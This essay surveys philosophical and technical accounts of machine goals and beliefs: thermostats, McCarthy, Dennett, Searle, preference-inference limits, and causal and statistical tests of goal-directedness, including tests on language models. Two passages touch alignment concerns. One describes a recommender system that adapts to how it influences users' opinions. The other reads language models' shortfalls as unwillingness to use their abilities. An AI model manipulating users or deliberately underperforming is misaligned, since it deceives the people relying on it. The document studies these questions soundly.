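- A householder takes a thermostat off the wall, sets it to 60 °C and connects it to a bell, so that it rings if there is a fire.
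- A property manager wants fewer complaints about the heating in an office building. A computer varies the control program at random, runs each version for a day, and makes further copies of those that produce the fewest complaints. After a year, the surviving program keeps the office of one frequent complainer at 23 °C and lets the other rooms drift. Nobody wrote down 23 °C or chose that office.

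Most of the verdicts below are inferences from the accounts, whose authors did not discuss these machines.

| What fixes purpose or function | Accidental missile | Thermostat as fire alarm | Controller found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback toward a goal (1943) | Reaching heat | No goal, since nothing corrects the temperature | 23 °C in one office |
| Needs and a stake | None | None of its own | None of its own |
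| A purpose someone has for it | None | Warning of fire | Fewer complaints |
| Wright's formula | None | Warning of fire | 23 °C in one office, and fewer complaints |
| Proper function | None | Warning of fire for the alarm, heating for the thermostat in it | 23 °C in one office, and fewer complaints |
| Contribution to a capacity | The sensor guides it to heat | The strip sets off the bell | The sensor helps keep one office steady |
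| Structuring cause | An accident, and so nobody's reason | The householder's reason | Selection among programs, and so not the controller's own reason |
| Observers' values | None until someone uses it | Warning of fire | Fewer complaints |
| Dennett's use and interpretation | Whatever best makes sense of it | Warning of fire | As genuine as a goal from natural selection |
| Contribution to an agent's goal | None | Warning of fire | Fewer complaints |

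The accidental missile shows that what a thing is for can differ from what it tends toward. Millikan and Nahas are right that it is not for anything, but it tends toward heat, so a pilot who sees it coming has every reason to release a flare. Wright can accept both points because he defined goal-directed behaviour separately from function. On his definition, behaviour is for the sake of G if it tends to bring G about and occurs because of that tendency. Millikan reads this "because" as depending only on present dispositions, in which case the missile's turns are for the sake of reaching heat even though the missile has no function. She regards this as a fault in Wright's theory, but it could equally be a reason to keep function and goal-directedness as separate concepts, where she wants only one.

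Conversely, a thermostat rewired as a fire alarm gains a new use but loses its feedback, because ringing a bell does not cool the room. On the 1943 definition of teleological behaviour, it no longer has a goal. If the householder connected the switch to a sprinkler instead, the water would lower the temperature and restore the feedback. Canguilhem claimed that a machine's purpose is rigid, so that one kind of machine cannot take over the work of another. The thermostat is only an apparent counterexample, because it took a person to see that a switch for comfort could also serve for safety, and to rewire it. Its new purpose is therefore borrowed from that person.

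The controller found by search causes the most trouble for the argument from makers and users. The manager wanted fewer complaints, but the program has no connection to the telephone. An observer who opened windows in different offices would find that the program resists temperature changes in only one of them. If the complainer moved to another floor, the program would keep heating her old office to 23 °C while the complaints increased. The manager's aim for the search did not determine what the program's corrections tend toward, so the first premise is false of the program's goal in this sense. It remains true of what the program is for.

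By Dretske's distinction, the program is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. Earlier versions succeeded or failed, and this one is a copy. He likewise did not think that animals perform inherited reflexes for their own reasons. He would have had more grounds for crediting the program with a reason of its own if it had adjusted itself during the year, as the rat did. Jonas would still object that an office at the wrong temperature is no loss to the program, and nothing here answers that objection. But it is hard to maintain that the program's goal is borrowed, because before the search nobody, including the manager, intended to keep that office at 23 °C.

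## Ascribing beliefs and goals because it predicts well

A technician visiting the office building could use the surviving program's goal without knowing how the program works. If he assumes that it wants one office at 23 °C, he can predict what it will do when someone opens a window there, and he need not look for a broken sensor in the rooms where the temperature drifts. If the assumption keeps giving correct predictions, one can ask what more it would take for it to be true and not just a convenient fiction.

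### The thermostat's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that it can be literally correct to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. He considered ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair it. He added that ascription is most straightforward for machines whose workings we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for machines whose workings we hardly know.

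McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives it no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. The thermostat does not need to understand the concept "too cold", because those words belong to the language of the person describing it.

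He did not try to define each belief by the behaviour it produces. Someone may think you are thick-headed and be too polite to say so. Instead, he proposed judging a whole assignment of beliefs at once. Let B(s, p) mean that the machine, when it is in state s, believes the sentence p. An assignment B is better the more it meets conditions like these:

- The beliefs are consistent, and include the obvious consequences of some of the others.
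- They change in reasonable ways, for example through observation or inference.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- No smaller set of beliefs accounts for its behaviour and changes of state equally well.

The last condition means that a stone gets no beliefs, since it does nothing for a belief to account for.

McCarthy admitted that engineers can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs or goals to it, and that he used the example partly to provoke. He had a slightly better example from his own house. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. In fact a valve had stuck. The two hypotheses helped him decide where to look, but so would the hypothesis that one of the thermometers was reading low.

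Beliefs are harder to replace in his example of a computer that many people share. When a user complains that the computer will not run his program, the explanation may be that the system believes he has just had a turn or has used up his quota. People can often test these hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works, but stating them in mechanical terms would require a long search through the code.

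### The three stances

Daniel Dennett's account centres on prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to what the object is made of and what is acting on it. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the object will work as designed, and so can tell from an alarm clock's dial when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, however, only the physical stance helps.

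The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett's rule for the second step is to ascribe to the object, as beliefs, all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The strategy sometimes narrows the possible actions without identifying a single one. A chess position typically allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Someone who assumes that the opponent wants to win can ignore the rest, even without knowing which of the six she will choose.

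Applied to a household thermostat, the three stances look like this:

| Stance | What the predictor assumes | Prediction when the room cools |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The metals in the strip, its dimensions and the air temperature | The strip straightens and closes a circuit |
| Design | This is a working thermostat set to 20 °C | The furnace comes on |
| Intentional | It wants the room at 20 °C and believes that the room is colder | It turns on the furnace |

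Dennett recommends the third strategy, and he also holds that to be a believer just is to be a system whose behaviour one can predict "reliably and voluminously" with it. He applies the strategy to people, mammals and clams, and his electrician used it to protect Dennett's water pump, reasoning that lightning wants to find the best way to ground.

Dennett answers the worry that such a generous criterion might make everything a believer by requiring the ascription to add predictive power. His example is the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

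If the lectern wanted to be in the lecture room, it would try to get back after two students pushed it into the corridor, but it stays there. Someone could say that it now believes the corridor is the centre of civilisation, or knows that it has no legs, but only after seeing what it did. By contrast, someone who ascribes a goal of 20 °C to a thermostat can predict in advance that opening a window will make the furnace burn more fuel.

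The design stance, however, gives the same prediction about the thermostat as the intentional stance. Dennett calls the intentional interpretation a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people with little mechanical aptitude. If this kind of usefulness were enough for having beliefs, the thermostat would have beliefs for its owner but not for an engineer, which Dennett regards as intolerable.

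In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett suggested a stricter rule, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many kinds of stimulus. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so saying that the animal wanted food and did what it thought would provide it unites otherwise unrelated facts. The thermostat does not meet this condition, because the bending of one strip explains everything it does. McCarthy could reply that the beliefs he ascribes are the same for all possible thermostats, whether they contain a metal strip, a tube of mercury or an electronic sensor. But "it turns on the heat below the set point" also describes them all. There is therefore a fair case for ascribing goals to the thermostat, in the 1943 sense of what a machine's corrections tend toward, but a poor one for ascribing beliefs.

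### Searle's objection and two replies

John Searle objected in 1980 that McCarthy had lost the distinction a science of the mind is supposed to explain. Searle argued that such a science starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, and that this fact is a counterexample to any theory that implies otherwise. He added that a real belief can be strong or weak, hesitant or dogmatic, and has conditions under which it is true. He saw none of these features in a thermostat. He thought people talk as though thermostats had beliefs because tools are extensions of people's own purposes.

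McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he had never said all machinery has beliefs. His 1979 paper ascribes beliefs to most machines "capable of problem solving performance", and says in a note that beliefs are hard to ascribe to cars, although cars are more complex than thermostats. His example of a proper use of belief ascription is telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child already understands fooling and thinking, so she can predict what will happen without being taught about metals.

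McCarthy also compared thermostats with the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we only counted sets with one member or none, but the system still includes those numbers. The comparison shows that a trivial case can belong to a theory built for harder ones, but not that thermostats belong in a theory of belief. Without 0, 5 − 5 would have no answer, whereas a theory of human belief would lose nothing obvious if it left thermostats out. McCarthy (1983) gave a more practical reason for starting with simple cases. If we checked machines against a list of the qualities that make up a human mind, present machines would fail, and we would lose the help of everyday psychology in understanding them. He preferred to ask about each quality separately.

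Dennett replied to Searle in *The milk of human intentionality* (1980). His argument in *True Believers* also bears on the objection, although he does not name Searle there. He grants that the thermostat is as degenerate a case as anyone could take seriously, and says that people differ from it enormously, but only in degree. He sees "no magic moment" at which real representation begins in the series from a thermostat through household robots to a human being.

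Searle can accept the series and still deny that it starts with a small amount of belief, just as a bucket can fill drop by drop after starting empty. Dennett therefore needs a reason to think that the thermostat already has a little of what people have. His best reason comes from imagining what happens as an engineer improves the thermostat.

### A thermostat with more connections

Dennett says that even "the room is too cold" is, strictly speaking, too specific a belief to ascribe to the simple thermostat. An engineer could connect the same control mechanism to a float and a pump to regulate the water in a tank, or connect it differently to regulate the speed of a train. The mechanism alone justifies ascribing only the belief that some A is too F. The belief is about this room and this boiler only because somebody has connected the device to them.

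Suppose the engineer now gives the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. She teaches it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. It could not control a train's speed, for example, because a train has no shivering occupants whose comfort depends on how fast it goes. Dennett concludes that such additions narrow the possible interpretations until only one is left in practice, though never in principle.

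Enriching the thermostat helps with the candle case, where the simple thermostat's behaviour left open whether it was mistaken about the room or right about its sensor. The enriched thermostat could see people shivering and hear them complain. If it then disregarded its sensor and turned on the furnace, its behaviour would favour the belief "the room is cold" over "my sensor is warm". Someone could still fool it, but they would need both the candle and people in the room pretending to be comfortable.

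### Between behaviour and organisation

Dennett's criterion, like that of Rosenblueth and colleagues, refers only to behaviour. But he claims that it also severely constrains a believer's internal organisation, because the number of situations a versatile device must handle grows explosively. Suppose the enriched thermostat distinguishes 3 temperatures, 10 degrees of shivering, 100 spoken remarks and 365 dates. A table listing a response to every combination would need 3 × 10 × 100 × 365 = 1,095,000 rows, and one more sense with ten settings would raise this to nearly 11 million. A device of reasonable size therefore has to work out its responses from more general principles.

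He expects some version of a language-like code in the brain to turn out to be the solution, but insists that this is a hypothesis. He considers it beyond doubt that people's behaviour fits a pattern of beliefs and desires. The claim that a matching pattern of inner sentences produces that behaviour is separate and could be false.

Functionalists include inner states in the definition of belief. They would therefore deny that Block's machine, which looks up its replies, has beliefs, because it lacks the necessary internal structure. Taken literally, Dennett's criterion would count the machine as a believer if it were reliable enough, and the missing structure would matter only as a reason why nobody could build it.

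Both views exclude the lectern, Dennett's because the ascription predicts nothing new, and the functionalist's because the lectern has no inner states that respond to its surroundings and cause it to act. Functionalists disagree about the thermostat. Its strip does one thing that a belief does, since cold straightens it and this turns on the heat. But unlike a person's belief that it is going to rain, the strip's position cannot combine with different desires to produce different actions, so a functionalist who requires that flexibility will say that it is not a belief.

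McCarthy is closer to the functionalists than his thermostat example suggests, because he assigns beliefs to a machine's internal states. He thought a behaviourist who tried to define each quality of a computer by its behaviour would get nowhere, and could predict nothing without supposing that it had a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure. He also wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace, because this description may help whoever has to repair it. An observer using Powers's test would find that nothing controls the temperature of that room.

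### The observer as interpreter

In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, but they did not say when an observer is entitled to that interpretation. Dennett supplies a standard for this. The interpretation is right if an observer who adopts it can reliably predict a great deal that she could not simply have read off beforehand.

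One objection is that this again makes purpose depend on human beings. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, put it to Dennett as a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles involved, as an engineer predicts a thermostat's behaviour. They do not need the intentional stance. If having beliefs depends on the stance being useful, people would have beliefs from one another's point of view but not from the Martians'.

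Dennett answered that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would not understand what they had predicted. Dennett held that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". He returned to the idea in *Real Patterns* (1991).

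He supports this with a contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer a call from her husband. He is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to calculate every turn of the journey, including the braking that prevents a collision. The human's success looks like magic to him.

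McCarthy defended ascription on different grounds. He imagined robots living in Life, a mathematical world in which simple rules determine whether each square of a grid is on or off. The robots know these rules completely, and they know the state in which their world began. But any simulation they run is slower than the world, so they can never use one to predict what another robot is about to do, and they need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another instead. McCarthy said that all his reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program whose code we have come from similar limits on what we can find out and calculate. The Martians have no such limits, so most of his reasons would not apply to them. But he also noted that ascribing beliefs may yield general statements about a program that no finite number of simulations could establish. That reason would still apply to the Martians, because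 even a perfect calculator who worked through one case after another could miss a generalisation.

The same reply works for the thermostat. A Martian might calculate what happens in a room when someone opens a window, when ten guests arrive and when the sun comes out, and never notice that the sensor ends up near 20 °C each time, but the pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. This is a good defence of the 1943 essay against the charge that purpose exists only in the observer's interpretation, at least for machines that correct errors.

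This approach is less successful at showing which purpose a machine has. Dennett's second step asks what the system ought to believe given "its purpose", so the predictor seems to need to know the purpose already. The predictor could try different combinations of belief and goal and keep whichever predicts best. But as Taylor's account showed, a missile that wants heat would fly the same course as one that wants aircraft but mistakes flares for them. McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs might favour heat as the goal. By the same reasoning, though, we should ascribe to the thermostat over the candle only the belief that its sensor is warm, in which case the child has not fooled it. McCarthy says the child has fooled it, presumably because the people who bought the thermostat wanted a warm room.

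Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may sometimes be about equally good, and that it is then an objective fact that neither is better. McCarthy (1986) told him in a letter that such cases are rare, need some symmetry in the problem, and get too much attention from philosophers. He argued from code-breaking. If each letter of a message stands for another, XQQX could be "noon", "deed" or "peep", but as a message gets longer, the chance that two different solutions both make sense becomes minute. In notes on Searle from the same year, McCarthy (1986) gave about 20 letters as the length at which such a cipher has a single solution. He expected any reasonably elaborate robot to have only one intentional interpretation too.

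In this comparison, a thermostat is like a very short cryptogram. Its three states fit a cold room, a low tank or a slow train equally well, while the enriched thermostat is like a message long enough to rule out most alternatives. But a cryptogram has a correct solution because somebody wrote the message before encoding it, and there is no such original for a missile's beliefs. McCarthy also allowed that an interpretation might be settled except for "some minor detail". Whether a missile is pursuing aircraft or heat could be such a detail, although the difference would matter to a pilot deciding whether to release a flare.

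## Statistical and causal tests for goals

McCarthy expected any reasonably elaborate robot to have only one sensible interpretation, just as a long enough cipher has only one solution. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a mathematical reason to doubt this. It shows that even an observer who knows what a system would do in every situation cannot work out the system's goal without assuming something about how well it pursues goals.

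### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann considered machines that learn what people want by watching them. This is difficult because people make systematic mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An observer who assumed that people chose their offers well would be wrong about how much they valued the goods.

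To separate wishes from mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann use three terms:

- The policy, π, is what the system does in each situation.
- The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a score, and represents the goal.
- The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains the system's skill as well as its biases and errors.

A planner p and a reward function R together explain an agent's policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is. A chess champion's play is therefore consistent with the goal of losing, given a suitable planner.

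Scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose that (p, R) is the explanation we want. Let −R be the reward function with the sign of every score reversed, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its reverse. Then

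(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

In the reversed pair, the system has the opposite goal and is completely unable to achieve it. This pair predicts exactly the same behaviour as the original, and its program is hardly longer in any reasonable programming language.

Suppose a room warms by 1 degree every ten minutes when the furnace is on and cools by 1 degree every ten minutes when it is off. One reward function gives higher scores to temperatures nearer 20 °C, and its reverse gives higher scores to temperatures farther from it.

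| Room now | Furnace | Room in ten minutes | Score for being near 20 °C | Score for being far from 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | on | 19 °C | −1 | 1 |
| 18 °C | off | 17 °C | −3 | 3 |
| 22 °C | on | 23 °C | −3 | 3 |
| 22 °C | off | 21 °C | −1 | 1 |

A thermostat that competently seeks 20 °C picks the action with the higher score in the fourth column, so it heats at 18 °C and not at 22 °C. A thermostat whose goal is to avoid 20 °C, but which always picks the action with the lower score in the last column, behaves the same way. Opening a window would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same response. In a third explanation, the thermostat has no goal, every score is zero, and the planner just contains the rule for the switch.

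Armstrong and Mindermann show that explanations like the third are among the simplest available for any policy. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person's wishes and biases would be more complex, because it has to include many judgements about what counts as a mistake.

The result does limited damage to the 1943 account of purpose. If a goal is just the state to which a system's corrections return it, the perverse explanation of the thermostat gives it the same goal as the ordinary one, because the room returns to 20 °C on both. The difficulty arises when a goal is something the system could be mistaken about. The missile's two possible goals, heat and aircraft, are an example, because each can be paired with a planner that produces the same flights.

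An observer can infer a system's goal by assuming something about its planner. Observers commonly assume that the system is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out the perverse thermostat. But it also leads an observer to conclude that flares are the goal of a missile that chases them every time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, and infer that people must share further assumptions. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them.

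Another possibility is to examine an agent's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is betting as though his is stronger. She decides to call, so the better hand will take the money. Alice may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. If we could see that her brain estimates her chances of winning from the cards, and that she calls when they are above 50 per cent, we would conclude that she wants the money. If her brain instead estimates her chances from Bob's manner, and she calls when they are below 50 per cent, we would conclude that she wants Bob to win.

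They add that this works only if we know what the symbols in her procedure stand for. The same problem can arise with a computerised thermostat. Its program might calculate how far the room will be from 20 °C after each possible action and choose the action with the smallest result. The thermostat would appear to seek 20 °C if the programmer called that number "cost", but the same instructions would describe a thermostat that always fails if the number were called "reward".

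### Comparing agents with devices

An observer may not need to know which goal a system has to judge whether it has one. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that connects its inputs with its outputs, while an agent has a goal and mostly chooses the best actions for reaching it. If the observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, then

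P(agent | record) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent explanations together gave to the actions in the record, and D is the same for the device explanations. Each is a weighted average over many possible goals or rules, so a set of explanations that could fit almost anything gives little probability to what actually happened.

The thermostat is a good case for working this out by hand. Suppose that an observer checks it 100 times. On 50 occasions the room is too cold and the furnace is on, and on the other 50 it is too warm and the furnace is off. If the thermostat is an agent that wants 20 °C, let ε be the probability that it takes the wrong action. When every value of ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of 100 right actions is

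∫₀¹ (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰ dε = 1/101.

An observer who treats the thermostat as a device has to learn two rules, one for when the room is cold and one for when it is warm. With fifty cases of each, this hypothesis gives the observed behaviour a probability of 1/51 × 1/51 = 1/2601. The hypothesis that the thermostat has a goal gives that behaviour a higher probability because it needs only one rule.

But the observer must also allow for other goals the thermostat might have had. With 25 equally likely set points, A falls to 1/2525, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.51. The probability is 0.72 with 10 set points and 0.20 with 100, so it depends heavily on which goals the observer considered possible. These results agree with Orseau and colleagues' informal view that the thermostat is on a "knife edge", because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

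The calculation gives the same probability for the ordinary thermostat and the perverse one. If the goal is to be far from 20 °C, all 100 actions are wrong, and the probability is ∫₀¹ ε¹⁰⁰ dε, which is again 1/101.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ different rules. In their results, a lower score means that the explanation gave the triangle's path a higher probability:

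| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then goes to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

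The scores are negative natural logarithms, so a difference of 6.85 in the second row means the path was about 940 times as probable for an agent. The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed still counted as an agent, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction would have led it there.

The result in the fourth row depends on an extra assumption by Orseau and colleagues, that the agent could occasionally change its goal. Without this assumption, the triangle scored 92.1 and would have counted as a device. The last row shows a different weakness. The method gave the random triangle a 92 per cent probability of being a device only because it had to classify the triangle as an agent or a device, and neither explanation predicted its path well.

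The experimenters could make the triangle take any path they liked, so when it appeared to want the magenta balloon, it was more like a gun in someone's hands than a torpedo. The method can detect that a goal explains a path, but it doesn't show whether the goal belongs to the thing that moved.

### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does what something trying to block the pipe would do. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Discovering Agents* to argue that someone who looks only at what a system actually does can mistake an accident for an agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, so the rock is not one, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

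They illustrate this with a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but the floor is icy and the mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three quarters of the time, it does better by trying to go left. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and changes its choice is an agent.

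Their test uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the system a chance to find out, and sees whether any other mechanism changes in response. Suppose that the mechanism of V responds to the mechanism of W. Then V is a decision, and W is something that the agent values for itself, if two further conditions hold:

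1. V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else.
2. V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything.

The mouse's position fails the first condition. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse was, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. The cheese meets both conditions, so the graph correctly shows it as the goal.

In the graph for a heated room, the thermostat's switch affects the temperature, which affects the occupants' comfort. Kenton and colleagues discuss what happens if the heater starts to cool the room instead. The other rows come from applying the rest of their test.

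| Change | Thermostat alone | Thermostat with its designers |
|---|---|---|
| "On" now cools the room | Same switching rule | They reverse the rule |
| Occupants now prefer 16 °C | Same switching rule | They lower the set point |
| "On" cools the room, but comfort no longer depends on it | Same switching rule | They have no reason to reverse the rule |
| Occupants prefer 16 °C, but the switch is disconnected | Same switching rule | They have no reason to lower the set point |

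By this test, the thermostat alone makes no decisions and is not an agent. Once the model includes the designers, the switching rule responds to its consequences, and comfort is the goal. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. The training process is an agent, but the finished program usually is not, because it no longer adapts. They admit that it may seem inconvenient to consider how a system came about, but they think it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

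This intervention is a harder test than opening a window to tell the two heaters apart. An open window changes the temperature but leaves the thermostat's usual response effective, whereas a heater that cools makes that response counterproductive. The torpedo of 1943 would also fail, because it would turn away from every ship if someone crossed the cables to its rudder. A controller that learns by trial which of its outputs heats the room would pass without any help from its designers. The definition therefore seems closer to Perry's idea of purpose, which requires learned means, than to the 1943 idea of feedback.

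If the model includes the designers, a gun together with its makers is as much an agent as a torpedo together with its makers, because gunsmiths would turn the barrels round if guns started firing backwards. Neither version of the model therefore separates the gun from the torpedo, as Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to do. Kenton and colleagues also accept that the result depends on which variables the observer includes. If the graph of the heated room leaves out comfort, the test will show the temperature as the goal.

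Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to the causal test. Designers who wanted people to be uncomfortable, but always chose the worst means to that end, would adapt in the same way as competent designers who wanted people to be comfortable. Kenton and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming that agents make the best choice in every situation. Their test can show that the designers respond to comfort, but the conclusion that they want it depends on this assumption.

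The test can still correct mistakes about machines. Earlier researchers had proposed that a system recommending articles should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, which they thought would remove any incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that programmers commonly build such models from records of how past users reacted to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which is evidence that the influence is not just a side effect.

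### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure of degree instead, which also starts from Dennett's intentional stance. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision between n actions, their measure is

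MEG = max over β of E[ln q(action) − ln(1/n)].

Here q is the probability that the observer assigns to the system's action, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The observer makes q proportional to exp(β × the expected value of the action for the goal). If β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β increases, better actions become more likely. Taking the maximum lets the observer choose the level of competence that fits best, so an imperfect agent can still get a positive score.

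Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

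A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They note that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. That would separate seeking from avoiding, but it requires assuming that a system does not want to avoid a result it reliably gets.

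Unlike correlation, the measure is always zero for a variable the system cannot affect. The heating in the earlier example closely tracked the weather, but the thermostat would score zero for any goal about the weather.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent toward it. As they made the agent choose more of its moves at random, its score fell toward zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to four, giving the agent the best policy each time. Its score for reaching the target fell because more policies would now have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. When they had a computer search for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path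 better than the one they had given it.

They also proved a theorem which implies that, if the missile's turns are linked to the destruction of an aircraft only through the final distance between the two, the missile must score at least as high for some goal about that distance as for any goal about destruction. This is one reason why a search for a machine's goal tends to end at something close to the machine. In the extreme case, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, as a clock would for moving its hands as clocks do. The observer therefore has to choose variables other than the system's own actions, and she will miss any goal about something she did not think to measure.

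Computing the score also requires access to the environment, to see what other policies would have achieved. The score can change when the environment does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals might be those that still predict its behaviour in new circumstances, but they leave this to later work.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to large language models, programs trained on great quantities of text that can carry out tasks described in words. A failure by such a model is hard to interpret, because it may lack the skill or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing a model's performance on a task with what its skills should allow:

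GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result).

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, with a random error of about 10 per cent per measurement. Averaging nine measurements cuts the error to a third. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and used its errors to calculate how tall its towers should be. Random pairs of blocks average 15 cm. If a model's towers should average 17 cm given its measuring skill, but actually average 16 cm, then GD = (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

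In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and build them, while one action in five went wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Many estimated heights reasonably well when that was their only task but much worse when it was part of a larger one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, scoring close enough to 1 that the researchers could not be certain they fell short. Prompts designed to motivate the models helped only somewhat. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

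Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a model's unwillingness to use its abilities, and report that it differs from the decline in performance on longer texts. But combining several skills may itself be a skill that a model lacks, in which case the formula would count an inability as a lack of effort. The researchers also set the goal in their instructions, so their score measures how fully a model pursues a goal it was given. A thermostat would score 1 because it has no unused skill.

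One of Everitt and colleagues' additional tests resembles Tolman's idea that an agent with a purpose persists until it succeeds. A model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, which falls when it reaches a certain height, and the researchers see whether the model tries again. Another test counts how many measurements a model takes before it answers. Everitt and colleagues warn that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may reflect a habit rather than a purpose. The same doubt applies to the behaviour of Lorenz and Tinbergen's goose, which continued the rolling movement after the egg was gone.

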